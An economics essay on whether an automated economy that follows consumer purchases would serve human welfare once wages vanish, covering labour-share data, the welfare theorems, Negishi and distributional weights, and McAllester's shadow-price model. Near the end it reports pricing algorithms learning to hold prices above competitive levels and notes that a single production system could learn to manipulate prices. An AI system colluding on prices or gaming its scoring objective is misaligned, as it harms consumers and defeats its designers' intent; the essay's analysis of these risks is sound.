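# Does market demand still track human welfare once people stop earning wages?

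## The question and what it depends on

A fully automated economy, with no human labour in manufacturing or management, would still need a rule for deciding what to produce. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (July 2026), the computer scientist David McAllester proposes that the AI systems running such an economy should provide what people want, as shown by what they buy. He likens market pricing to a democracy in which people vote with their purchases. If shoppers buy more bread and fewer candles, the machines bake more bread. McAllester regards this responsiveness as one form of alignment between the economy and human values.

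Most firms already produce what they expect people to buy. In McAllester's economy nobody works, so the money people spend would come from unearned income instead of wages. Some of it might be transfers, which are payments from a government or other body that asks for no work in return, and some might be dividends, rents or interest on things people own. Would an economy that follows purchases still serve human welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, if people paid for those purchases with unearned income?

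### How wages connect production to people

In present economies, most working-age adults both sell their labour and buy goods. Firms need their labour and pay for it, workers spend the pay, and firms compete for that spending by making things workers want. Because nearly everyone with work to sell has money to spend, producers have a reason to cater to them. Workers also have leverage, since a firm or a state loses its output if they withhold their labour. A transfer can replace the pay as long as somebody keeps paying it, but it does not restore that leverage.

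The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, has fallen in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures it for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of gross domestic product (GDP). Workers received 52.8% of these businesses' output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026), down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The measure includes an estimate for the self-employed, whom the Bureau assumes earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

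The share is lower on a wider measure, gross domestic income, which counts all income from production in the country. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The country is on course for its first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The share can fall without pay falling, if profits grow faster. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter.

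Consumer spending makes up roughly two-thirds of US GDP. If employees spent every dollar of their wages and benefits, they would cover about three-quarters of that spending. The rest has to come from the self-employed, pensioners, owners of capital, people who receive transfers, and borrowers. Unearned income therefore already pays for a good part of what Americans buy, but no large economy has tried doing without wages altogether.

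### Whether wages will fade

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a compact argument that labour's share will shrink to nothing. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, and he assumes that computing power grows without limit. Machines eventually take on every task that growth depends on. From then on an hour of human work is worth only the computing power it saves. In the simplest case, where growth depends on all tasks, total output is

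Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's stock of computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate all human workers, and A converts computing power into output. Workers together earn A × H, so their share of income is H/(Q + H). The number and skills of workers limit H while Q keeps growing, and the share tends to zero. Restrepo values human work at billions of people times 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, against a long-run total for the economy that could reach 10^54. Ten billion people at the top of that range would supply about one part in 10^26.

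Wages do not vanish in this model. Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, because a competitive economy could always set some of them apart to produce in the old way, and would do so if that yielded more. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy also limits output, workers producing in the old way would have to compete with AGI production for it and could earn less than before, although Restrepo expects AGI to expand those supplies too. Even if wages hold up, a rule that follows purchases could give people little weight, because they could earn what they earn now and still account for a negligible part of all spending, unless they also owned computing power or received a share of its returns.

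Alex Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce?*, doubts that labour will become so marginal. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, people grow richer in real terms and spend more on things whose value lies partly in the person who provides them, such as teaching, care, live performance and handmade goods. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food became cheap, spending and jobs moved elsewhere. Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but 21% to that of an AI-generated one. He concedes that labour's share of income may fall, but argues that it will remain substantial.

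A few weeks earlier Philip Trammell had worked through the same idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and come down on the other side. He begins with a case in which the taste for human work wins. Let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-provided ones. Machine-made goods matter ten times as much here, but the satisfaction they give has a ceiling. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which for machine-made goods is 10e^(−K), so spending on them is proportional to K × 10e^(−K). That product shrinks towards zero as K grows. The supply of human work stays fixed and keeps its value, and labour's share of spending rises towards 100%.

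Trammell thinks it is a mistake to assume a fixed ceiling, because inventors keep raising it. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and that singers would then collect nearly all income. Singers collect almost none of it today, because people came to want new goods such as cars and smartphones. Human providers also compete with machines for people's time, since an evening spent with a human performer can't be spent on machine-made entertainment that may be far better. Trammell concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it. In the comments under Imas's essay, a writer who calls Trammell's analysis "mine" adds that what the rich buy today depends on the goods now available, so it is weak evidence about a future with new ones. That is a fair objection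 to much of Imas's evidence, but history is weak evidence for Trammell's view too, because no past invention could teach a class or nurse a patient unaided.

In an October 2026 experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested directly whether buyers prefer human work. They had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and had an AI design others alone. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, buyers offered real money to play. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those with a human designer. In the pooled data from all three studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed each game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two premiums was well within chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer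 also made no difference.

This is evidence against any general premium on human involvement, but it applies to only part of Imas's case. Every game in the market had AI-written code, so none was handmade in the ordinary sense. Play lasted about a minute, and buyers never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between maker and buyer might bring out a preference that a label does not, and familiarity is much of what people pay for in a teacher or a therapist.

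So the dispute is unresolved, but we can still examine the question about demand by assuming that wages have ended, however likely that is, and that people live on transfers or income from capital.

### What a purchase shows

Market demand is what people buy at given prices, and it depends both on what they want and on how much money they have. A man who buys a $15 pizza instead of cooking the vegetables in his fridge adds one pizza to demand. If the pizza had been $25, he might have cooked. His purchasing power is the money he can spend, whether it comes from wages, dividends or any other source. His neighbour is hungrier but has only $3 to last the weekend, so he adds nothing to the demand for pizza.

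Someone who saw only the sale could infer that the man preferred the pizza at that price to his own cooking. Economists call this a revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what a person chooses, not from what he says or how he fares afterwards. The sale doesn't show whether he had resolved that morning to eat better.

Whether the pizza was good for him depends on what welfare is, and philosophers give three main accounts. On the first, his life goes better when he gets what he wants, though this doesn't settle whether Friday's craving or the morning's resolve is the want that counts. On the second, what matters is how his life feels to him, so the pleasure of the meal and any heartburn at midnight both count. On the third, some things, such as health and freedom, are good for people whether or not they want them. The three accounts give roughly the same answer for most pizzas,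 but different answers for a gambling habit or a comfortable life with no say in how it is run. Sales figures alone are mainly evidence of welfare on the first account, and only if people's choices match their wants.

### Four conditions

Demand tracks welfare when producing more of what sells makes people's lives better. This requires four conditions, none of which holds fully in today's wage economies. A fair assessment of an economy without wages therefore compares it with today's economies rather than with an ideal one.

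Market demand reflects everyone's needs only if everyone has money to spend. If a machine responds only to purchases, nothing prompts it to feed a hungry neighbour who has no money. McAllester acknowledges that rich people have more influence over what markets produce than poor people, whose needs are more pressing. He remarks that prices would better reflect human value if all consumers had the same basic income, then sets the matter aside for the sake of his model. Economic theory can establish whose wants affect a market and by how much. Records of markets with many poor buyers show what producers did when people needed a lot but could afford little.

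Choices also have to reflect what is good for the chooser. Even with equal incomes, demand would not track welfare if people regularly bought things that left them worse off. Without wage work, people would choose with more free time and no working day to organise it, though this need not make them worse judges of what is good for them. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare people's choices with how they fare afterwards. Trials of unearned income also give some evidence of how people spend money they did not work for.

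A third condition is that what matters to people must either be for sale or reach them some other way, as clean air, fair courts and friendship mostly do now. Work may be another example. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 87.5% of the designers at least moderately enjoyed making their games and 80.7% were at least moderately proud of the result. If buyers preferred the AI's games, that work would end, and GDP would not measure the lost enjoyment. Studies that separate having a job from being paid can show how much of this loss an income would make up for. Resource-rich states offer evidence on public services, since their governments can fund schools and hospitals without taxing wages.

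Finally, people have to keep their purchasing power over time. An economy could meet the other three conditions at first and fail this one decades later. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that after AGI nobody would miss their work. People who live on transfers therefore depend on whoever pays remaining willing to do so, and small owners of capital depend on the law to protect their property. Writers on gradual disempowerment fear that people will lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them. Models of automated economies can show who ends up with the purchasing power under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are right. States that live on oil revenue provide historical evidence, including the cases behind the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth tends to worsen government, growth or living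 standards. The comparison is only partial, though, because those states still employed people and sold their oil to economies that ran on wages.

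## What welfare economics proves about demand and welfare

The first and second fundamental theorems of welfare economics are two general results about how well markets serve people. Both concern an economy in competitive equilibrium, where all markets clear at the going prices. *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (Debreu 2013, first published in 1954) defines equilibrium as a state in which consumers cannot do better without spending more and firms cannot raise their profits.

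In a small example economy without wages, there are 100 robot-hours a day, and each hour makes either one unit of medicine or one yacht. Person A owns 90 of the hours and person B owns 10. Neither works. They rent out their hours at $10 each, so A has $900 to spend, B has $100, and under competition a unit of either good costs $10. A spends a tenth of her money on medicine and the rest on yachts, while B spends all of his on medicine. A therefore gets 9 units of medicine and 81 yachts, and B gets 10 units of medicine. In total, the robots make 19 units of medicine and 81 yachts.

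### The first theorem

By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem assumes that people have settled preferences and would always prefer some small change to what they have. It also assumes that buyers and sellers are too small to influence prices, that buyers know what they are getting, and that everything people care about has a price or an owner, so a factory cannot spoil its neighbours' air for free. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem also assumes, usually without stating it, that whoever chooses is the one whose welfare counts. The paper revises the theorem for economies where AI systems choose on people's behalf.

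To prove this, suppose a different allocation would make B better off and A no worse off. B would have bought his new bundle already if he could have afforded it, so it must cost more than $100. A's new bundle must cost at least $900, because otherwise she could have bought it and used the change to make herself better off. Together, the two bundles cost more than $1,000. But 100 robot-hours make exactly $1,000 worth of goods at these prices, whatever the mix, so the economy cannot produce both bundles.

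With any number of people and goods, the inequality is

p·x′₁ + p·x′₂ + … + p·x′ₙ > m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

where p is the list of prices, x′ᵢ is the bundle proposed for person i, and mᵢ is that person's income. The right-hand side is the value of everything the economy has to offer. Firms have already made that value as large as it can be at these prices, because each of them maximises its profit. The proposed bundles cost more than that, so nobody can supply them.

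This argument uses only the amount of each person's income, so it holds whether A's $900 is a surgeon's pay, a dividend or a monthly cheque from the government. Labour is one of the things a person may own and sell, but the proof does not require anyone's labour to be worth anything.

"Better off" here means getting more of what one prefers, so the theorem assumes, without evidence, that people's choices are good for them. It also assumes perfect information and a complete set of markets. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that when either condition fails, competitive equilibria are generally inefficient, and a government with no better information than anyone else could in principle improve on them.

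### The second theorem

The second theorem is that for any Pareto efficient allocation, there is some distribution of property from which competitive trade will reach it. A society that dislikes its market outcome can therefore redistribute property and let people trade, without controlling prices.

This theorem needs stronger assumptions. Preferences must be convex, which roughly means that people like a mixture of goods at least as much as the extremes. Production must also be convex, which rules out economies of scale. A medicine that costs a billion dollars to invent and a few cents a dose to copy breaks this condition, because a firm that charged a few cents a dose would never recover the billion. Software has a similar cost structure, so an automated economy may fit the assumption worse than a farming economy. In a companion paper, Perrier adds conditions for economies with very capable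 AI systems.

In the robot economy, suppose 40 of A's hours pass to B, so that each now has $500. Their tastes and the prices stay the same.

| | A owns 90 hours, B owns 10 | Each owns 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine for A | 9 | 5 |
| Yachts for A | 81 | 45 |
| Medicine for B | 10 | 50 |
| All medicine | 19 | 55 |
| All yachts | 81 | 45 |

The robots follow purchases equally well in both columns. Both outcomes are efficient because B can get another unit of medicine only if A gives something up. The amount of medicine nearly triples even though nobody has become sicker or values yachts differently.

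### Whose welfare a market maximises

One can state more exactly what the robots are maximising. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium is also the solution to a planner's problem. Give each person i a welfare weight αᵢ, which sets how much that person's welfare counts in the total, and look for the feasible allocation that makes

W = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

as large as possible, where uᵢ is person i's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the person prefers. If each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, there is a set of weights for which the planner's best allocation is exactly the market's.

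The weight that works is αᵢ = 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the extra utility that person i would get from one more dollar. A shopper who spends sensibly gets the same λᵢ from the last dollar spent on each good, since otherwise he would shift money between goods. Multiplying by 1/λᵢ makes everybody's last dollar count as one unit in the total. The planner then gains nothing by moving a dollar's worth of goods from a rich person to a poor one, however much more the poor person would enjoy it. An extra dollar usually matters less to the rich, so their λ is low and their weight is high.

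With logarithmic utility, these weights are each person's share of total purchasing power. If A's utility is 0.1 log(medicine) + 0.9 log(yachts) and B's is log(medicine), they spend their money in the proportions described above. An extra dollar is worth 1/m to someone with m dollars, so each person's weight is proportional to m, and the market in effect maximises 0.9u_A + 0.1u_B.

We can check this against the first column of the table. One more unit of medicine would raise B's utility by about 1/10, and one more yacht would raise A's by about 0.9/81, or 1/90. B's gain is nine times as large, but multiplying it by 0.1 and A's by 0.9 makes the two equal, so the robots keep making yachts. When each person has $500, the weights are equal and so are the unweighted gains, at 1/50 each. From the first column to the second, A's utility falls by 0.59 and B's rises by 1.61.

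Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale had found a closely related result in 1959. They considered buyers with fixed budgets Bᵢ and showed that the market allocation maximises

B₁ log u₁ + B₂ log u₂ + … + Bₙ log uₙ

One property that *Matching Markets* (2021) uses to motivate this formula is that splitting a buyer into two people, who have the same tastes and share the old budget, doesn't change what they get in total. If nine people with A's tastes and $100 each replace A, the robots still make 19 units of medicine and 81 yachts. McAllester's comparison of markets to a democracy holds in this sense, with A casting nine votes and B one.

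Eisenberg and Gale worked with linear utilities, for which each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last. According to *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019), Eisenberg later extended the result to every utility function for which doubling all the goods doubles the utility. A and B fit this condition if we write A's utility as medicine^0.1 × yachts^0.9 and take the logarithm afterwards. Real shoppers generally don't fit it, because it implies that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are, and families spend a smaller share of their budget on food as their incomes rise.

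How much the weights rise with purchasing power also depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money, so the weights rise in proportion to money. If the value falls faster, the weights rise more than in proportion. For example, if a dollar is worth m^(−1.4) to someone with m dollars, a rate of decline within the range governments have used, A's weight is about 22 times B's instead of nine times. We can't tell from sales figures which number is right, because the same purchases are consistent with both.

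Some climate economists have deliberately put Negishi's weights into their models. In the 1990s William Nordhaus and Zili Yang built a model that divided the world into regions. Without such weights, its best policy would have included large transfers from rich regions to poor ones, because money does more good in poor regions. The weights kept those transfers out of the results so that the model could be used to study emissions. Elizabeth Stanton objected in 2011 that this made the existing distribution of world income part of the definition of the best climate policy. A rule that machines should follow purchases also makes the existing distribution of income part of what counts as best, whether or not anyone intends it.

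### Efficiency without survival

In the example so far, B could always afford some medicine. Standard proofs that a competitive equilibrium exists similarly assume that everyone could stay alive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993) drop this assumption in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*. They take up Amartya Sen's argument that people can starve for lack of purchasing power even where there is enough food, and ask whether this could happen in a perfectly competitive market.

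Their main example is a farming economy whose people differ only in how much land they own. In an illustrative version, growing a tonne of grain takes one hectare and six months of work, and a person needs a tonne a year to live. There are 150 hectares and 100 people, 40 of whom own no land. The land can grow 150 tonnes a year, 50% more than everyone needs, but farming all of it takes only 75 people working full time.

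If all 100 people were alive and looking for work, they would include 25 more workers than the land can employ, and competition for jobs would drive the wage towards zero, which landless people cannot live on. In the equilibrium that Coles and Hammond find, a year's work pays exactly one tonne. At that wage 15 landless workers survive and the other 25 starve, while the landowners eat 2.25 tonnes each on average. This outcome is Pareto efficient. All the land is in use, so another worker would add no grain, and keeping one more person alive would mean that somebody else ate less.

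Coles and Hammond conclude that starvation of this kind is not a market failure in the economist's sense, because the outcome is still Pareto efficient, which is all the first welfare theorem guarantees. They also prove that the starving cannot help themselves by leaving the market and trading with one another, because they own too little to live on.

When labour is even more plentiful, the wage in the model falls to zero, and only people with enough land to feed themselves survive. Machines that did all the farm work at almost no cost would have the same effect on anyone who lived by selling labour. Restrepo's proof that workers as a group would not lose does not apply here, because land is scarce.

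In the same model, everyone can survive without wages if the government taxes the rent on land and divides the proceeds equally. With everyone alive, labour is in surplus and the wage is zero, so each hectare earns its owner the full tonne it grows. A tax of two-thirds raises 100 tonnes, one for each person, so nobody starves. The landowners still share the remaining 50 tonnes. Handing out the grain directly would work just as well.

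A subsidy on food prices, by contrast, saves no one in this example. It raises the price farmers receive by the amount of the subsidy, which raises rents and wages, but the taxes that pay for it cancel the increase in income. Shoppers face the same prices with the same incomes as before. Coles and Hammond point out that this result depends on the assumption that land and labour combine in fixed proportions, and they do not offer it as a general case against food subsidies. Their model also describes a single moment, whereas real famines unfold over months as harvests fail and families leave home, and malnutrition often kills through disease. They doubt that a more realistic model would change their conclusions about efficiency. The example proves what can happen in a perfect market but does not estimate how often it would.

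### Redistribution when nobody works

Even if a transfer can keep everyone alive, governments can't redistribute in the way the second theorem requires. The theorem relies on lump-sum transfers, whose size does not depend on anything the payer or the recipient does. A lump-sum tax on high earners would have to depend on their ability to earn, whether or not they used it, and no tax office can observe that ability. Governments tax actual earnings instead, which makes work less rewarding. If A were a surgeon, a tax that moved $400 of her $900 to B might lead her to perform fewer operations, leaving less to share.

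In the robot economy, A owns machines that run for 100 hours a day whoever collects the rent. Redistribution raises the output of medicine from 19 to 55 without reducing work, because people do no work in this economy. The best case for optimism about an economy without wages is that lost work, the obstacle that has done most to limit redistribution, would shrink as the need for redistribution grew. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) confirms the idea in a formal model, where a constant tax on consumption acts as a tax on the wealth people start with and does not distort their saving, though evasion and administrative costs would limit it in practice.

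The argument is strongest for robots that already exist. New ones have to be funded by saving, which some taxes discourage. Someone who saves $100 at a return of 5% a year has $432 after 30 years. A 40% tax on each year's return leaves 3%, and the $100 grows only to $243. If A responds by buying more yachts and fewer robots, B's children may have less medicine than under a lower tax. A single surprise levy on existing robots would avoid this, but only if owners believed it would never be repeated. Owners could also hide robots or move them abroad. An economy without wages would therefore still face a trade-off between sharing output and expanding it, and the theorems do not show how large it would be.

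### Equal money and unequal needs

Even a perfectly equal division of money would leave some people much worse off than others. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else does. A planner who wanted the largest total utility would give the disabled person less money, because extra money adds less to his utility. With logarithmic utility, the disabled person would get a third of the money and the other person two-thirds. Sen objected, and proposed that a person who is worse off than another at every level of income should receive more, but did not specify how much more.

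We can't identify such people from their purchases. If B's illness halved the utility he got from every unit of medicine, he would still spend all his money on medicine, and the robots would make exactly what they made before. Demand depends on how a person ranks the things he could buy, so we can't infer from it how well his life is going overall.

Sen later argued for judging people's situations by what they can do and be, such as moving about freely or being well nourished, and treated income as one means to these things. Disabled people often earn less and also need more money to reach the same standard of living. He cited estimates by the economist Wiebke Kuklys that about 23% of people in families with a disabled member in Britain had incomes below the poverty line, and that the figure rose to about 47% after allowing for the extra costs of disability. An equal transfer to everyone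 would address the low earnings but not the extra costs.

Larger transfers for people with greater needs bring back part of the information problem. If disability raises a person's payment, some people will have a reason to exaggerate, and officials will have to check claims and will make mistakes. The end of work would not make those checks easier. Officials can see that someone uses a wheelchair, but chronic pain is much harder to verify.

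Someone also has to decide what distribution to aim for. The second theorem matches each efficient outcome with a distribution of property but does not rank the outcomes. An economy in which A owns all 100 robot-hours and B dies is efficient. Coles and Hammond remark that giving a dictator whatever he prefers is also efficient, and conclude that the Pareto criterion is ethically inadequate without a judgement about distribution. Voters, a government, or whoever controls the machines might make that judgement. An instruction to produce what people buy assumes that someone has already made that judgement.

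### Correcting willingness to pay

Governments face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether to build a road or tighten a safety rule. In cost-benefit analysis, officials usually value a project by adding up what each person would pay for its benefits and subtracting the costs. Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so this method gives people the same unequal influence that they have in a market. Distributional weights are a way to correct it. Instead of adding up plain dollars, the analyst calculates

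weighted net benefit = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ, with wᵢ = (ȳ/yᵢ)^η

where bᵢ is the net benefit to person i in dollars, yᵢ is that person's income, and ȳ is average income. The exponent η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At η = 0 every dollar counts the same. At η = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. These weights are the reverse of Negishi's and cancel the advantage that money gives in a market.

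Suppose the robot economy, with its original incomes of $900 for A and $100 for B, can build either a marina or a clinic, but not both, at the same cost. A would pay $90 for the marina and B would pay $20 for the clinic, so the marina is worth much more in unweighted dollars. Average income is $500, so at η = 1 A's weight is 5/9 and B's is 5. With these weights, the marina is worth 50 and the clinic 100.

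One might go further and apply the weights to all purchases, so that the robots responded to weighted demand. This would change what the robots make but not how much money people have to spend. With η = 1, A's $900 and B's $100 would each count as 500, and the robots would make 55 units of medicine and 45 yachts, just as they do under equal incomes. If the goods were sold for whatever people would pay, medicine would fall to about $3.45 a unit, and B, who would still have only $100, would get 29 units instead of 50. A, who cares much less about medicine, would get the other 26. This is inefficient, because A would gladly swap some of her medicine for the yachts that the robots could have made in the same hours, and B would lose nothing by the swap.

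For this reason many economists would rather leave the weights out and redistribute through taxes and transfers. They also worry that weighting would approve wasteful projects. At η = 1.4, a dollar for B counts for as much as $22 for A, so a project that cost A $20 and gave B a benefit worth $1 would pass the test, even though a cash transfer could do far more for B at the same cost to A. This is a good objection where such transfers actually happen, but where they don't, using the unweighted sum means treating the existing distribution as though it needed no correction.

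Governments differ on whether to weight gains and losses by income. In Britain, the 2022 edition of the Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, set η at 1.3 and allowed officials to use weights where they thought it worthwhile. At that value, an extra pound for someone on half the average income counts as about £2.46. The US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a similar option in November 2023, with η at 1.4, when it revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses from a rule but provides no weights for adding up those gains and losses.

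## An automated economy told to follow consumer prices

McAllester bases the objective of his automated economy on consumer prices as they stand, without distributional weights. He asks whether such an economy needs a central planner or could leave decisions to competing agents, and whether pursuing this objective automatically could go wrong as the economy changes.

### Commodities, processes and rates

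The model has N commodities and K processes that turn some commodities into others. Each process k runs at a rate zₖ, which cannot be negative. At a rate of 1, it uses up an amount Inₖᵢ of commodity i per day and makes an amount Outₖᵢ. The economy also has an endowment of resources such as land, which supplies Endowᵢ of each commodity without any process having to run. Net output of commodity i is therefore

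xᵢ = Endowᵢ + z₁(Out₁ᵢ − In₁ᵢ) + … + z_K(Out_Kᵢ − In_Kᵢ)

A plan is feasible if no xᵢ is negative, because processes can't use more of something than the economy has.

The robot economy fits this description if its 100 robot-hours a day are the endowment. One process turns an hour into a unit of medicine, and another turns an hour into a yacht. With the original incomes of $900 for A and $100 for B, the processes run at rates of 19 and 81, which uses all the robot-hours. McAllester calls a commodity internal if production uses all of it and consumers never buy it. Robot-hours are therefore internal, while medicine and yachts are external because consumers buy them.

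External commodities sell at whatever prices lead consumers to buy exactly the amounts on offer. Internal commodities have no consumer market, so McAllester sets their prices to zero. He counts a plan as optimal if no small feasible change would add to the value of output at current prices:

p₁dx₁ + p₂dx₂ + … + p_N dx_N ≤ 0

Suppose the robots made 50 units of each good. A and B together spend $190 a day on medicine and $810 on yachts, so medicine would sell for $3.80 and yachts for $16.20. Moving an hour from medicine to yachts would add $12.40 of output at those prices, so the plan fails the test. The robots should keep moving hours, rechecking prices as they go, until both goods sell for $10.

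The test considers only small changes, so a plan can pass without being the best one. Setting some prices to zero makes this a serious problem. If the robots made 100 yachts and no medicine, medicine would count as internal and have a price of zero. Switching an hour to medicine would appear to give up a yacht for nothing, so the plan would pass, even though B would give all his money for a few doses. McAllester acknowledges that putting an internal commodity on sale might improve the objective even when his condition shows no improvement. In practice, the machines would have to offer trial quantities of goods nobody can buy yet.

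### Shadow prices

Robot-hours are priced at zero in this scheme, but one more would add $10 of output. Economists call this $10 the shadow price of a robot-hour. McAllester's main theorem is that a plan is optimal in his sense exactly when there are shadow prices for the internal commodities at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. In the robot economy, both active processes use an hour worth $10 to make goods worth $10. An outdated boatyard that needed two hours per yacht would lose $10 on each, so no profit-seeking agent would run it. Agents who looked only at prices and their own technology would have no reason to depart from the plan a central computer would choose.

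One half of the proof starts from any small change to the plan, which speeds up some processes and slows down others. Changing the rate of a process that breaks even doesn't affect the total value of commodities, counted at actual and shadow prices together, and starting an idle process can't raise it. A feasible change can't push an internal commodity's net output below zero, so the internal part of the total can't fall, and the consumer part therefore can't rise. The other half, that an optimal plan always has such prices, comes from the standard theory of constrained optimisation.

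The mathematics goes back to a 1939 Soviet text, published in English as Kantorovich's *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1960). In Leonid Kantorovich's first example, seven machines make an item that consists of two parts, and the aim is to produce as many complete items as possible, not to maximise what consumers would pay. If each machine makes both parts in equal numbers, the result is 77 items a day, while a better division of the work yields 86. Maximising the value of output appears only as a variant. Kantorovich also contrasted Soviet planning with capitalism, where an owner makes whatever has the highest price at the moment. Shadow prices can therefore be calculated for a ministry's list of products just as they can for consumer spending, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either objective.

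Break-even prices do not always determine what agents should do. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, describes a factory that wants equal amounts of two kinds of peeled wood. One machine can peel 10 units of either kind in a day, and another can peel 20 of the first kind or 40 of the second. The best plan yields 20 of each, and at the prices that support it, the first kind costs twice as much as the second. The second machine then earns the same whatever it peels, so its operator could depart from the plan and peel only one kind all day at no loss. In a consumer market, a glut would lower the price and prompt a correction. This works only if the corrections eventually settle down, and Gardner notes that Kantorovich's own method of adjusting prices step by step might cycle instead.

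McAllester says that Kantorovich is generally credited with showing that decentralised production is the most efficient. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1975 Nobel prize in economics, which Kantorovich shared with Tjalling Koopmans, Bentzel credited Kantorovich with the idea that managers could make production decisions separately, without loss of efficiency, if they used shadow prices. Koopmans gave him less credit. In *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), Koopmans recalled that Kantorovich had made some early remarks on decentralisation but not gone much further, and that Koopmans and others had developed the idea. He also warned that the method doesn't carry over to industries with economies of scale, which McAllester's model rules out by assuming that doubling a process's rate doubles both its inputs and its outputs.

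### Whose money sets the prices

Because every process breaks even, all the money consumers spend goes to whoever owns the endowment. In the robot economy, $1,000 of sales equals the value of 100 robot-hours at their shadow price of $10. Nobody earns anything by working or by running a firm. The model does not specify who owns the endowment, so it leaves open whose purchases will set the prices.

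McAllester sets aside two other fairness problems besides the greater purchasing power of the rich. The same need can matter more or less depending on a person's health, and people may have different fundamental values.

McAllester's remark about an equal basic income would hold only if that income were most of what people had. Suppose a government taxed robot rents at 60% and paid A and B $300 each. A would have $660 and B $340. The robots would make about 41 units of medicine, up from 19 but short of the 55 that equal incomes would produce. His remark fits an economy in which total incomes are equal, with nobody keeping more income from capital than anyone else. His point about health would still apply in that economy, as Sen's example of the disabled person shows.

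### Following prices and moving them

McAllester describes the objective as maximising consumption weighted by price. Two short calculations, not taken from his paper, show that this phrase could describe very different objectives for a machine.

In the first, everyone has a fixed money income and spends all of it. If M is the sum of all incomes, then

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N = M

whatever the economy produces. In the robot economy, sales come to $1,000 with 19 units of medicine and 81 yachts, and also with 50 of each. The robots could even make a tenth as much of everything, sell it at ten times the price and still take in $1,000. An instruction to maximise total sales would therefore give them no guidance at all.

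Only the rule in the optimality condition gives any direction, which is to raise output where it is worth more at current prices. Starting from 50 of each good, moving an hour to yachts adds value at a rate of $12.40 an hour by this rule. Total sales don't change, because the fall in the price of yachts and the rise in the price of medicine cancel the gain. The rule excludes those price changes by design.

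For A and B, each price is the sum spent on a good divided by its quantity, so the rule of following prices maximises 190 log(medicine) + 810 log(yachts). The weights are dollars, as in Eisenberg and Gale's result. With other tastes, the rule may not maximise any fixed objective. McAllester acknowledges that his proof treats prices as if they were the slope of one.

The second calculation concerns one good that takes up a small part of people's budgets, so that they can shift money between it and other things. It costs nothing to make, and x units sell at a price of p = 10 − x dollars. A system that follows the price keeps raising output as long as the price is above zero, and stops at x = 10. The value to buyers, counted as the most they would have paid for each unit, is the area under the demand curve:

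∫₀¹⁰ (10 − x) dx = 50

A system that maximises revenue, x(10 − x), stops at x = 5, where the price is $5 and revenue is $25. Buyers value those five units at $37.50. They lose a further $12.50 of value because the system holds back the other five units they wanted, which would have cost nothing to make.

A system that takes prices as given behaves differently from one that learns to move them, and which one engineers end up with could depend on a detail of how they score it. Suppose five units sell at $5 each, but six would sell at only $4 each. If the score values extra output at the current price, making a sixth unit raises it by about $5. If the score is sales revenue, the sixth unit lowers it by $1, from $25 to $24. Small competing firms take prices as given because they can't change them. A single system that ran all production could change them, so its designers would have to make it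 behave as though it couldn't.

Dividing production among many AI agents may not solve the problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. It also cites evidence from German petrol stations, which began to use algorithmic pricing in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms try too few prices. In some simulations, forcing them to try more brought the results closer to competition.

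### When AI delegates do the buying

In these examples people do their own shopping, but they could use an AI delegate, a system that chooses or buys on a person's behalf. Delegates could bring real markets closer to the textbook kind, because they can easily compare many offers. But Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can spell out a person's preferences over every possible purchase, so delegates will sometimes choose badly. Even if prices stay the same, a person may get a worse basket of goods than he could have had. If many delegates choose badly, they also change prices, which then no longer reflect how much people want one thing relative to another.

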